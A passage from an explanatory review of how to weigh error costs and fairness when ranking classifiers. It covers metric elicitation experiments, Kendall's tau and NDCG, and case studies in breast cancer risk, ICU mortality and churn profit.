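Averaging the costs directly has a different problem, because the result depends on the unit of cost. If a miss and a false alarm together always cost 1, the average cost ranks classifiers as the midpoint does, at a ratio of 3. If a miss always costs 1, the implied ratio is about 2.6. If a false alarm always costs 1, the average cost of a miss is infinite, and the rule that flags everyone comes first. The underlying problem, as Adams and Hand point out, is that losses under different pairs of costs are not comparable.

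The LC index is the probability that one classifier costs less than another minus the probability that it costs more, regardless of the size of the difference. If all values of w from 1/2 to 1 are equally likely, the index is 1 for C over A, about 0.48 for C over B and 0.33 for B over A. These figures express confidence in each ranking, but a classifier with a high index could still cost much more in the few cases where it loses.

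Adams and Hand built the distribution from three numbers: the lowest, highest and most likely cost ratios. For heart disease they assumed a range of 2 to 20, with 16 most likely. The index was 0.89 in favour of quadratic discriminant analysis, even though the simpler linear discriminant analysis had the higher AUC (0.831 to 0.814). The test set had only 78 people, so a few different patients might have changed the result. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* argues for a uniform average between a lower and an upper bound because bounds are more intuitive than the parameters of a bell-like distribution.

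### Three or more weights

With more than two kinds of error, the set of possible weights has corners instead of endpoints. If three nonnegative weights add up to 1 and each is at least as large as the next, the corners are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Any other weights (u, v, z) that meet these conditions are a mixture of the three corners, with shares u − v, 2(v − z) and 3z. Because total cost is linear in the weights, a classifier that costs less than another at all three corners costs less for all weights that meet these conditions.

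At the corner (1, 0, 0), only the worst kind of error matters. At (1/2, 1/2, 0) the two worst kinds matter equally, and at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all three kinds do. A classifier is therefore certain to have a lower total cost than another if it makes fewer of the worst errors, fewer of the two worst kinds combined, and fewer errors overall.

Suppose a hospital tests three triage systems on 1,000 patients. The worst error is sending home someone who needs emergency surgery, the next worst is delaying someone who needs treatment that week, and the mildest is calling back a healthy person.

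| System | Emergencies sent home | Treatments delayed | Healthy people called back | Two worst together | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 3 | 10 | 40 | 13 | 53 |
| H | 5 | 9 | 45 | 14 | 59 |
| J | 4 | 5 | 60 | 9 | 69 |

G beats H for any costs in the known order, even though it delays one more treatment. The order does not settle whether G beats J, because J makes fewer errors of the two worst kinds combined. It does not settle whether H beats J either. Each additional weight adds a corner to the set of possible weights where the ranking might reverse, so the order alone tends to settle fewer pairs as the number of weights grows.

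This description of the possible weights is known as Paelinck's theorem. *An elementary proof of Paelinck's theorem on the convex hull* (1991) notes that methods based on it can sometimes identify the preferred option without numerical weights. The centroid gives every corner equal weight, but Hatefi objects that nobody has shown that a decision maker finds all the corners equally plausible. Hatefi's alternative weights the corners by how well each performed in simulations. With two weights, this moves w only from 0.75 to about 0.756, so it hardly matters here.

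The corner check also works on the fairness weights in the combined score. Suppose a team knows only that a gap in false negative rates is at least as serious as an equal gap in false positive rates. Classifier D has a gap in false negative rates, and classifier F has an equal gap in false positive rates. They tie when the violation weights are equal, and F has no weighted violation when all the weight is on false negatives. F is therefore never worse than D, whatever the trade-off weight λ.

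If only false negative gaps counted, F would also beat E, which has no gaps but makes more errors, at every λ below 1. With equal violation weights, E beats F when λ is above 1/6. Knowing which gap is worse is therefore enough to rank D and F, but not E and F.

### An order of costs is not an order of rate weights

The order has to apply to the quantity that the weights multiply. In weighted accuracy the weights multiply cases, so it is enough to know that one missed patient is worse than one false alarm. In other scores, including the one Hiranandani and colleagues use, the weights multiply error rates. These weights also depend on prevalence:

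average cost per case = prevalence × C_FN × false negative rate + (1 − prevalence) × C_FP × false positive rate

If 20% of people are positive, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 2, the weight on the false negative rate is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the weight on the false positive rate is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The false negative rate should therefore get half the weight of the false positive rate, even though a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. Among 1,000 people, raising the false negative rate by one percentage point adds two missed patients, at a total cost of 4, while raising the false positive rate by one point adds eight false alarms, at a total cost of 8.

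A developer who gives the false negative rate a larger weight than the false positive rate is assuming that a miss costs more than a false alarm by a factor greater than the number of negatives per positive. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, which implies that the factor equals that number. When positives are rare, the developer is therefore assuming far more than that a miss is worse than a false alarm.

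The mistake can make the endpoint test give the wrong result. If the weights multiply rates, equal weights correspond to balanced accuracy, so the two endpoints are balanced accuracy and recall. B scores higher than A on both, so the developer would conclude that B costs less whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm. But if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, A costs 30 and B costs 37.5.

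The midpoint also depends on whether the weights apply to rates or to cases. Weights of 3/4 and 1/4 imply a cost ratio of 12 on this test set if they apply to rates, so B ranks first, but a ratio of 3 if they apply to cases, so C ranks first.

The random weights in the experiments by Hiranandani and colleagues are constructed to have the same order as the reference preference's rate weights. A doctor who knows only that a missed tumour is worse than a needless biopsy doesn't know the order of the rate weights. To find it, the doctor would have to compare how many extra missed tumours and how many extra biopsies a one-point change in each rate would cause.

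## How closely do default metrics reproduce a known preference?

Arithmetic on three invented classifiers shows that a default weight can misrank a pair, but not how far a default ranking of many trained classifiers differs from the right one. To measure that, researchers can choose a set of weights, treat it as somebody's true preference, and rank the classifiers by it. They can then check how closely a default metric's ranking matches this reference ranking.

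Hiranandani and colleagues ran such a test in 2020, and *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reports another. In both, equal weights matched the reference rankings much less closely than weights recovered from a simulated person's choices between classifiers. In the 2020 test, random weights in the true order did better than equal weights on three of four data sets.

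### Two measures of agreement

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of models is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they don't. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, gives the usual definition:

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ all pairs

Four models form six pairs. If two rankings disagree on one pair, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

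Ordinary tau penalizes misordering the two worst models as much as misordering the two best. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives more weight to the top places. Each model has a grade, which is higher for models that are better according to the reference, and its gain is 2^grade − 1. NDCG divides each gain by log₂(place + 1), where place is the model's position in the ranking being scored, and adds up the results. It then divides this total by the total for the reference ranking.

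Suppose models 1 to 4 have grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so their gains are 7, 3, 1 and 0.

| Ranking by the metric | Kendall's tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 (same as the reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0.55 |

Swapping the two worst models barely changes NDCG, while swapping the two best lowers it by 0.16. Even the reversed ranking scores 0.55, so an NDCG that looks high may still reflect a poor ranking.

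A reader can convert ordinary Kendall's tau into the share of pairs on which two rankings agree, as *Signal and Noise* does. For four models, a tau of 0.67 means the rankings agree on five of the six pairs. But both experiments cite a weighted version of tau, in which some pairs count more than others, so their values can't be converted this way. They show only how close two rankings are on a scale from −1 to 1.

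### 100 classifiers and 100 preferences

In 2020, Hiranandani and colleagues trained 100 classifiers on each of four public data sets, using 60% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. They varied the settings of logistic regression, neural networks, support vector machines and LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees. They also included models trained under fairness constraints.

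| Data set | What the classifiers predict | Cases | Classes | Groups | Weights in a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Credit card default | 30,000 | 2 | 2, by gender | 5 |
| Adult | High income | 43,156 | 2 | 3, by race | 9 |
| Wine | Quality of a wine | 6,497 | 3 | 2, by colour | 13 |
| Crime | Crime rate of a community | 1,907 | 3 | 3, by race | 25 |

The team sorted the numeric outcomes in the wine and crime data into three classes. The groups in the wine data are red and white wines, so that data set tests the mechanics of the method but not fairness in any ordinary sense.

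The team then drew 100 preferences at random. Each had the form of the combined score, which weighs overall error rates against gaps between groups, and each produced a reference ranking. The team compared these rankings with those from an elicited score and from eight baselines. The elicited score had all its weights recovered from the simulated person's choices between pairs of classifiers. The baselines preset some or all of the weights:

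| Baseline | Error weights | Violation weights | Trade-off weight λ | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything preset | Preset | Preset | Preset | 2 |
| Only λ elicited | Preset | Preset | Elicited | 2 |
| Only error weights preset | Preset | Elicited | Elicited | 2 |
| Errors only | True | None | 0 | 1 |
| Fairness only | None | True | 1 | 1 |

The preset weights were either equal, with λ at 1/2 where λ was also preset, or random but in the true order.

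The elicited score ranked the classifiers almost perfectly, and the baselines did worse. Presetting even one component and eliciting the others reduced agreement with the known preference. Random weights in the true order ranked the classifiers better than equal weights on every data set except the one named "default". The paper shows these results in a chart without printed values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

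Hiranandani and colleagues don't explain the exception, but the number of weights may be part of the reason. In the default data, the order gives only three facts: which error rate counts more, which gap counts more, and whether gaps count more than errors. In the crime data, it ranks six error weights and up to 18 violation weights, so it carries far more information about the preference. A random weight in the right order can also be further from the true weight than an equal one, as sometimes happens with classifiers B and C. If many pairs in the default data had high break-even ratios, random weights would have done badly there.

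On the crime data, some baselines had a high NDCG but a weak tau, so they ranked the best classifiers roughly right and the rest poorly.

### What the papers call accuracy

Both papers call the equally weighted score "accuracy", but the weights apply to rates within each class, so the score is balanced accuracy. The same holds for three or more classes, where balanced accuracy is the share of each class that the classifier gets right, averaged over the classes. The misclassification rates of all the classes add up to the number of classes times (1 − balanced accuracy), so ranking classifiers by that sum gives the same order as ranking them by balanced accuracy.

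Accuracy and balanced accuracy can differ greatly. In a three-class example from Baygin and colleagues, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.890 and a balanced accuracy of 0.694.

Neither experiment therefore tested plain accuracy. If the random draws treated the two rates alike, the simulated preferences would centre on equal weights, which balanced accuracy uses. Plain accuracy weights the rates by prevalence, so when positives are rare its weights would be far from equal, and it would probably have matched the reference rankings less closely than the baseline called "accuracy" did.

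However, that would partly reflect how the team drew the preferences. At 20% prevalence, equal weights on the two rates imply that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. About half the simulated people would consider a miss even worse than that, and few would consider the two mistakes about equally bad, which is the preference that plain accuracy suits.

### Squared gaps

The follow-up gave the simulated people more complicated preferences, with squares and products of rates as well as the rates themselves. When a score squares the gap between two groups, a 20-point gap counts four times as much as a 10-point gap, whereas in the 2020 score it counts twice as much.

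For the main test, Hiranandani and colleagues trained 80 classifiers on each of four data sets, 20 from each of four model families. They kept the default and Adult data sets and added two larger ones, one with three classes and 98,528 cases and another, covtype, with seven classes and 581,012 cases. They again ran 100 trials with random preferences. One baseline used equal weights. The other kept the true weights on the plain rates and dropped the squares and products, so it relied on much more than the order. This second baseline generally ranked the classifiers better than equal weights did. On covtype it had a high NDCG but a low tau, as some baselines had on the crime data.

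The team ran a similar test with fairness on Adult and default, using gender as the group. The reference preferences combined error rates with squared gaps between men and women. The results, averaged over the simulated preferences, were:

| Score used to rank the classifiers | Adult, tau | Adult, NDCG | Default, tau | Default, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights on errors and on equalized odds gaps | 0.38 | 0.986 | 0.50 | 0.989 |
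| True error weights, no fairness | 0.59 | 0.988 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| Elicited, with plain gaps (the 2020 method) | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.997 |
| Elicited, with squared gaps | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

A tau of 0.38 is closer to no relationship than to a perfect match. Equal weights poorly approximated these preferences on both data sets, even though the weighting included a penalty for unfairness.

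Leaving fairness out hurt much more on Adult than on default, where the true error weights alone reached 0.91. One likely reason is that squaring shrinks small gaps almost to zero. A gap of 5 points becomes 0.0025, tiny beside error rates of 0.1 or 0.2. If the default classifiers had small gaps between men and women, the reference rankings would have depended almost entirely on errors, and a score that ignored fairness could reproduce them. The 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that developers can safely ignore fairness. It also doesn't show how well they would do knowing only the order of the weights, because this baseline had the exact error weights.

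The 2020 method still reached 0.96 and 0.97, although it assumes plain gaps, which is the wrong form for these preferences. Good weights seem to have mattered more in this test than the exact formula. The formula mattered a great deal in another test on the same two data sets, which left out fairness. The reference scores again included squares and products of rates, and plain weighted sums reached a tau of only 0.45 to 0.77, even though their weights came from the simulated person's choices.

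That test also shows that small differences in tau may be unreliable. On Adult, a weighted sum of the shares of each class that the classifier got right reached 0.61, while a weighted sum of the misclassification rates reached 0.77. With two classes, the share right and the share wrong in each class add up to 1, so the two sums can express exactly the same preferences. The gap of 0.16 must come from how the team fitted the weights or from chance.

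### Is the top choice safe?

NDCG was above 0.98 for every score in the fairness table, including the one with a tau of 0.38. A developer who needs only the best classifier might conclude that equal weights are good enough.

Whether that follows depends on the grades, and the two papers specify the exponential gain but not the grades. If the grades are the reference scores themselves, and four models score 0.90, 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, then ranking them in reverse order still gives an NDCG of 0.96, because almost any ranking scores well when the grades are this close together.

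The published averages, a tau of 0.38 and an NDCG of 0.986, suggest that the grades were close together. If 80 classifiers had grades from 0 to 79, swapping just the best two would reduce NDCG to about 0.88, so rankings with such a low average tau would be unlikely to have such a high average NDCG. With 80 classifiers of similar grades, first place contributes only about 6% of the total, so a poor first choice barely changes the score.

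The high values are still somewhat reassuring. If the grades were close together because the classifiers had similar reference scores, choosing the wrong classifier lowered the reference score only slightly. But a small difference in score can matter in practice. For example, a false negative rate two percentage points higher means 20 more missed patients for every 1,000 who are ill.

Neither paper reports how often the default metric ranked the reference's top classifier first, or how much worse the classifier it ranked first instead was. A developer needs both figures. NDCG and tau also rank the scores differently. On the dataset called default, the score that ignored fairness had a higher NDCG than the elicited score with plain gaps (0.9994 to 0.9974) but a lower tau (0.91 to 0.97).

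### What simulated preferences leave out

In both experiments, the same formula produces the simulated person's answers and the reference ranking. The near-perfect results for elicited scores therefore show that the method can recover a formula of roughly the right form, but not that people have such formulas in mind. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, acknowledges that real preferences may not fit the assumed form and warns that a wrong score could harm some groups more than others.

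No score built from gaps between groups can express a preference for individual fairness. That was the most popular category in *EARN Fairness* (2024), where researchers explained fairness metrics to people and asked which they preferred. Nine participants chose it because they thought group measures overlook differences between individuals.

The random weights in the 2020 test were also constrained to follow the true order. Real developers might get this order wrong, especially with 25 weights, and the test didn't cover that case. But it may understate how well a developer could do with the right order, because it used random weights instead of the midpoint, which does better on average in the two-class calculations.

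Agreement also depends on which classifiers are compared. A pool of 80 or 100 probably contains weak models that no team would put on a shortlist. Pairs in which one model is worse in every respect are easy to rank, so they raise tau for all the scores. Agreement could be lower on a shortlist where each model is better at something.

Both rankings in each comparison also used the same test cases. The crime data had about 763, an average of 85 for each of the nine combinations of class and group, so some error rates must have been rough estimates. These errors can't lower tau when both rankings share them, but the model ranked first might not perform best in use. Nobody deployed any of the models, so the experiments can't show whether the one the reference ranked first would have served people better.

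The 2022 paper includes a small study on cancer diagnosis with ten people. The study tested whether the recovered weights predicted each person's later choices, but did not compare default metrics with anyone's ranking of trained classifiers.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

These experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and more recent work has only partly filled the gaps. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) reports no known studies that compare classification scores by Kendall rank correlation, and only a few that use other correlations. The two experiments above come close but don't qualify, since they compare scores with a preference instead of with each other. Lombardo and colleagues compared metrics with total cost as the reference, but on random predictions.

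*Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) used Kendall's tau to compare measures of quality and fairness in recommender systems, treating two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9. Tau between quality measures and existing fairness measures ranged from −1 to 1, depending on the measure and the data. The study's new fairness measure and an older one never ranked the same model first. But the study compares the measures only with each other, so it can't show which of them is closer to what people want.

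Two studies from 2025 used real people. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 Americans to choose 20 times between two hypothetical models that predict who will be hired. Each pair of models differed on two of ten applicants. From these choices, they estimated how much each person valued seven metrics, three of them about fairness, and sorted people into five clusters. The two largest clusters, 745 people in total, showed no particular preference on the fairness metrics. A preference with a random λ usually gives fairness substantial weight, so the simulated people may have cared about fairness more than most of these participants.

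The estimates are probably noisy, because 20 choices are few for estimating preferences over seven overlapping metrics. One large cluster valued specificity and discounted precision, and the other did the reverse, although reducing false positives improves both metrics. The participants were also unusual, since 94.8% had experience developing machine learning models. Yokota and Nakao did not use the preferences to rank trained classifiers.

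*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a study of two working classifiers that label questions by whether they call for a subjective answer. The researchers picked 50 questions on which the classifiers disagreed and asked likely users of the feature to judge them. This is a practical way to choose between two models without setting weights, but one pair of classifiers is too few to test how well a metric ranks.

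*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends elicited scores to cover factors such as a model's price and speed. Its tests used synthetic data, so the preferences were again simulated.

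## Does the choice of metric change which real model is selected?

In several published comparisons, changing the metric changed which model was selected. A new metric can also reorder the models without changing which one ranks first, which doesn't matter to a team that deploys only one model. There is very little evidence on whether people fare better when the selected model changes.

### Breast cancer risk and a disputed threshold

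Tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects, so doctors recommend it only to women whose risk is high enough. They disagree on how high. An older standard is 1.66%, the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3%, and 2% is also common in the literature. By the threshold rule, these figures imply that leaving a future cancer untreated is 32 to 59 times as bad as treating a woman needlessly.

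With one agreed threshold, a developer could rank models by net benefit, a score from medical research:

net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold. The last factor is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at a threshold of 10%, nine false positives cancel one true positive. Among 100 people, classifier B finds 15 positives and raises 30 false positives, so its net benefit is 0.15 − 0.30 ÷ 9, or 0.117. That is as good as finding 11.7 positives per 100 people with no false positives. C scores 0.109 and A scores 0. At any one threshold, net benefit ranks classifiers by total cost, as weighted accuracy does.

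When the threshold is uncertain, researchers often plot each model's net benefit against it, a method called decision curve analysis. If the curves cross, the plot does not determine which model to choose.

The Brier score instead gives a single number, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive case, 0 for a negative one). Flores and colleagues explain that it also measures regret. Suppose a model gives a healthy woman a risk of 30%. The model flags her at every threshold below 30%, and a false alarm at threshold t has a regret of t. Her average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 100% is 0.3² ÷ 2, or 0.045, which is half her squared gap of 0.09. This ratio holds for every case, so the Brier score is twice the average regret if all thresholds are equally likely.

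The Brier score averages over all thresholds with equal weight, although doctors are not equally likely to use them. Thresholds between 1.66% and 3% make up only 1.3% of that average, and the rest comes from thresholds that no doctor would use for tamoxifen. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers raised this objection in 2017.

Flores and colleagues therefore average regret over only the plausible range. They raise predicted risks below the range to its lower end and reduce those above it to its upper end. They then average the squared gaps between the adjusted risks and the actual outcomes, and subtract what a perfect forecast would score after the same adjustment. Risks of 0.4% and 1.5% count the same, because neither leads to treatment at any threshold in the range.

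In their simulation of a condition with 20% prevalence, the ranking of tests depended on the range of thresholds. A highly specific test had the best ordinary Brier score (0.14, where lower is better), and a highly sensitive test had one of the worst (0.41). Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scored best (0.12 to 0.18). It also had a higher net benefit than the specific test at the 5% threshold.

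They then compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one with breast density as a predictor and one without. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and one of these used an internal threshold of 2% during training. The table also gives log loss, which is related to the Brier score and penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower is better for every score except AUC.

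| Model | AUC | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, 1.66% to 3% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic regression with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost tuned to 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The tuned model has by far the worst ordinary Brier score but the best restricted Brier score, 18% below the others. A developer using AUC would choose the logistic regression with density, and one using log loss would choose the plain XGBoost model by a very small margin. The tuned model still has the best restricted score if the ends of the range move moderately.

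The three other models have identical restricted scores, probably because they place nearly every woman on the same side of the threshold range and so lead to the same treatment decisions. If so, they hardly distinguish between women at these thresholds, while the fourth model does. Recalibrating the three might have closed some of the gap with the fourth. All four models separate the classes weakly, with AUCs of about 0.6.

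Flores and colleagues did not compare accuracy. Accuracy at the default 50% threshold would probably have been little help in choosing a model, because hardly any woman's risk is near that level.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) do report accuracy in *Beyond Demographic Balance*. They trained a neural network to predict which intensive care patients would die, using 17,883 stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They tested it on 4,400 other stays, of which 494 (11.2%) ended in death.

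The team compared this network with four altered versions. Three were meant to treat demographic groups more evenly. One left out the sensitive attributes, one reweighted the training cases, and one retrained the network's final layers on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The fourth version only rescaled the probabilities.

Reweighting scored well on accuracy and AUC, and its false positive rate was close to zero in every group. But its median sensitivity, the share of actual deaths it predicted, was only about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other versions. A hospital choosing by accuracy could easily pick the version that ranks last on sensitivity.

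The results for white patients show why accuracy is a poor guide here. The version with retrained final layers found 74.7% of the 304 deaths among 2,997 stays and wrongly flagged 20.6% of the survivors. Its accuracy was about 79%, whereas predicting that everyone would survive is 90% accurate. But the retrained version finds 227 deaths and raises about 555 false alarms, so it is better than predicting no deaths if a missed death is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, as most doctors would presumably say it is.

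Because the study applied the same 50% threshold to every version, it is weaker evidence about the models than about their decisions at that threshold. The reweighted version's high AUC means it ranked patients in roughly the right order, so a lower threshold might have let it catch many more deaths without too many false alarms. Al Noman and colleagues don't name a best version. They say that recommending one for use would require a clinically meaningful threshold or explicit costs for the two errors.

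The metric can also change how a single model is judged. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* examined APACHE IV, a standard severity score, as a predictor of death in hospital. Its AUC was noticeably higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. When the two groups were compared at the same death rate, however, accuracy was lower for African American patients, and the predicted probabilities were badly miscalibrated for them. The paper acknowledges that the data had too few African American patients to support general conclusions, and the example did not involve choosing between models.

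### Adding fairness to an automated search

Automated machine learning software tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and keeps the one that scores best on a chosen metric, so the metric directly affects which one it keeps. Simões and Correia (2026) ran one such program with two different metrics in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*.

The baseline score averaged sensitivity and the Matthews correlation coefficient, so this study did not test accuracy either. The second score gave that average a weight of 80% and fairness a weight of 20% (a trade-off weight λ of 0.2). The fairness part averaged the gaps between groups in the share of people flagged (demographic parity), error rates (equalized odds) and ROC curves. Each score produced 150 final models on each of three data sets, which covered income, credit card default and a Portuguese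 bank's marketing campaign.

The baseline search mostly chose complex ensembles, which combine many models. With fairness in the score, the search chose more varied models, shifted towards simpler ones such as logistic regression, and used about 36% less training data.

| Data set | Sensitivity, baseline | Sensitivity, with fairness | Change in demographic parity gap | Change in equalized odds gap | Change in ROC curve gap |
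|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 61% | −4.2% | −1.4% | +7.6% |
| Credit card default | 37% | 26% | −30.3% | −25.6% | −3.8% |
| Bank marketing | 48% | 39% | −28.5% | −13.3% | +5.1% |

Simões and Correia summarize the trade-off as a 14.5% improvement in fairness for a 9.4% loss in predictive performance. That seems a little generous, because a plain average of the changes in their main results gives a fairness gain of about 10.5% and a performance loss of about 11.5%.

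The losses were also uneven. On the credit card data, the fairness-aware models found 26% of defaulters instead of 37%. Some of the fairness gain there may have come from flagging fewer people, which shrinks the gaps automatically, as Žliobaitė warned.

The remaining equalized odds gaps were very large, between 0.63 and 0.97. Each gap compares the best-treated and worst-treated groups, defined by combinations of attributes such as age, race and sex. Some groups contain so few people that a handful of cases can determine the gap.

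This is clear evidence that a fairness term changes which models a search selects, but not that the new selection is better, because the 20% weight came from preliminary experiments rather than a judgement of how much fairness is worth.

### Profit as the yardstick

Phone companies try to predict which customers are about to leave so they can make those customers an offer. Missing a leaver usually costs more money than making a needless offer. In *Profit Driven Decision Trees for Churn Prediction*, Höppner, Stripling and colleagues (2017) designed ProfTree, which searches for the decision tree with the highest expected profit.

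They assumed that a retained customer is worth €200, an offer costs €10, contacting someone costs €1, and about 30% of leavers accept. On these figures, a missed leaver costs about €56 in expected profit and a needless offer costs €11, a cost ratio of about 5.

On 889 customers of a South Korean operator, ProfTree's tree had an error rate of 17.8% and an expected profit of €13.77 per customer. A tree from EvTree, a similar method that does not optimize for profit, had an error rate of 13.9% and an expected profit of €12.87. Choosing the more accurate tree would have reduced expected profit by €0.90 per customer.

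However, Höppner and colleagues compared the trees on the same customers they had used to build them. When they trained on half the customers and tested on the other half, repeating this with different splits, ProfTree earned 0.6% less than EvTree on this data set.

In a comparison of seven methods on six data sets, ProfTree had the highest expected profit on five and the highest error rate on five. Its gains over the best rival ranged from €0.001 to €0.24 per customer. The most accurate tree therefore often didn't have the highest expected profit, though the difference was sometimes trivial.

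Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *e-Profits*, estimated a separate value for each customer. They tested six models on IBM's sample data on 7,043 phone customers, 26.5% of whom left. The table shows results after they tuned each model for accuracy. The third column counts profit only from the 20% of customers rated most profitable to target.

| Model | Accuracy | Profit, top fifth | Profit, everyone flagged |
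|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 80.93% | 19,292 | 253,196 |
| CatBoost | 80.69% | 13,276 | 245,988 |
| XGBoost | 80.03% | 16,144 | 229,247 |
| Random forest | 80.03% | 4,532 | 190,975 |
| Gradient boosting | 79.84% | 8,910 | 225,756 |
| LightGBM | 78.80% | 25,073 | 224,246 |

LightGBM is the least accurate model but earns 30% more from the top fifth of customers than the most accurate one. If the company makes an offer to everyone flagged, the most accurate model earns the most, 13% more than LightGBM. The best choice therefore depends on the costs and on how many customers the company can afford to contact.

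The top-fifth figures need some caution because they amount to only 2% to 11% of each model's total, surprisingly little for a fifth of customers selected for profitability. The formula also assumes that every would-be leaver who receives an offer stays, while Höppner and colleagues assumed that about 30% do.

On a second data set, the most accurate model also earned the most overall, and in the top fifth it was at most 1% behind the best model. Both data sets have 7,043 customers, so they may be versions of the same data.

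Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, compared ways of making credit models fairer on seven real data sets, and measured profit alongside the usual scores. They concluded that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at a relatively low cost. Hardt and colleagues estimated that full equalized odds would cost a lender about a fifth of its profit. A partial reduction in discrimination should cost much less.

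The fairness measure that Kozodoi and colleagues recommend may miss some unfairness, though. It adds the gap in false positive rates to the gap in false negative rates, taken in the opposite direction. If both error rates are ten percentage points higher in one group than in the other, the two gaps cancel and the measure is zero. This can happen when a model predicts less well for a minority.

### When the ranking barely moves

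Models that a metric misranks are easy to construct. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) gives an example in which two models rank the same ten loan applicants, five of whom would repay. The first model has the higher AUC (0.80 versus 0.72), but its top three applicants include one who would default, while the second model's top three would all repay. A lender that approves three people should choose the second model.

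Real models don't always differ in this way. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compared models that predict loan default, including foundation models, which are trained in advance on many other data sets. The foundation models ranked in the same order on additional measures as on AUC, the study's main metric. Other methods led on some measures that depend on a threshold, such as accuracy and F1. The study set each model's threshold to maximize F1, so those comparisons reflect F1's shifting cost ratio.

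The clearest reversals involve a model trained for something other than a low error rate. Developers trained ProfTree for profit and the tuned XGBoost model for good decisions near a 2% risk. The three conventional breast cancer models were practically tied on most scores. A developer who trains every candidate for accuracy may therefore see little change after switching to a better metric, because the model that the metric would favour is not among the candidates.

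### Did the new choice help anyone?

None of these comparisons followed people after a different model was chosen. The restricted Brier score did not lead any woman to take tamoxifen, and the phone companies' profits were estimated with formulas rather than measured in actual campaigns. Al Noman and colleagues say that the real-world clinical benefit of their methods has yet to be established.

Existing records can't easily fill the gap, because using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. If a hospital flags a patient and prompt treatment saves their life, the flag looks like a false positive in the records. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A convincing test would randomly assign similar wards or branches to the model chosen by accuracy or the one chosen by cost, and then count deaths, needless treatments or defaults.

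The nearest thing to evidence from actual use is the external evaluation of Meta's ad system, which found that fewer people saw ads for opportunities even though the compliance metrics improved. The study tested a change to one system, not a choice between classifiers, but it measured what people received.

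## How can the missing weights be obtained, and whose are they?

Researchers supplied most of the weights in the comparisons above. A team that needs weights for a real decision can add up what each error costs, adopt a threshold that an expert body has published, or ask people how they weigh the errors. Each method relies on someone's judgement, and people can judge the same errors differently enough to change which classifier ranks first.

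### Accounts, thresholds and direct questions

When errors cost money, a team can calculate the cost ratio from business figures. In the phone company example, missing a leaver cost about five times as much as a needless offer, assuming that 30% of leavers accept an offer. If only 10% accepted, the ratio would fall to about 1.6, and classifier A, which flags nobody, would cost less than B. Such calculations also tend to cover only one party's losses. The ratio of 4.6 in the lending example includes the lender's losses but not those of refused applicants.

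Harm to health is harder to add up, but doctors already weigh it when they decide how high a risk must be before they treat. That threshold implies a cost ratio, as in the tamoxifen example. A team that adopts a published threshold also adopts the judgement of whoever set it. The threshold applies to only one treatment, because a drug with milder side effects would justify a lower threshold and therefore a higher cost ratio.

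A team can also ask people for the ratio directly, such as how many needless biopsies are as bad as one missed cancer. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, argued that AI developers should obtain policy makers' preferences between fairness and objectives such as accuracy, and then follow them. Hiranandani and colleagues describe this method as taking the measures of error and unfairness as given and using ratio questions to find the trade-off between them. They consider such questions hard to answer in practice.

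### Choosing between two classifiers

Metric elicitation recovers a person's weights from their choices between pairs of classifiers, without asking them to state a number. Each pair has a break-even ratio, the cost ratio at which the two classifiers are equally good, and the person's choice shows whether their own cost ratio is above or below it. If each new pair breaks even at the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves that range, as in a binary search.

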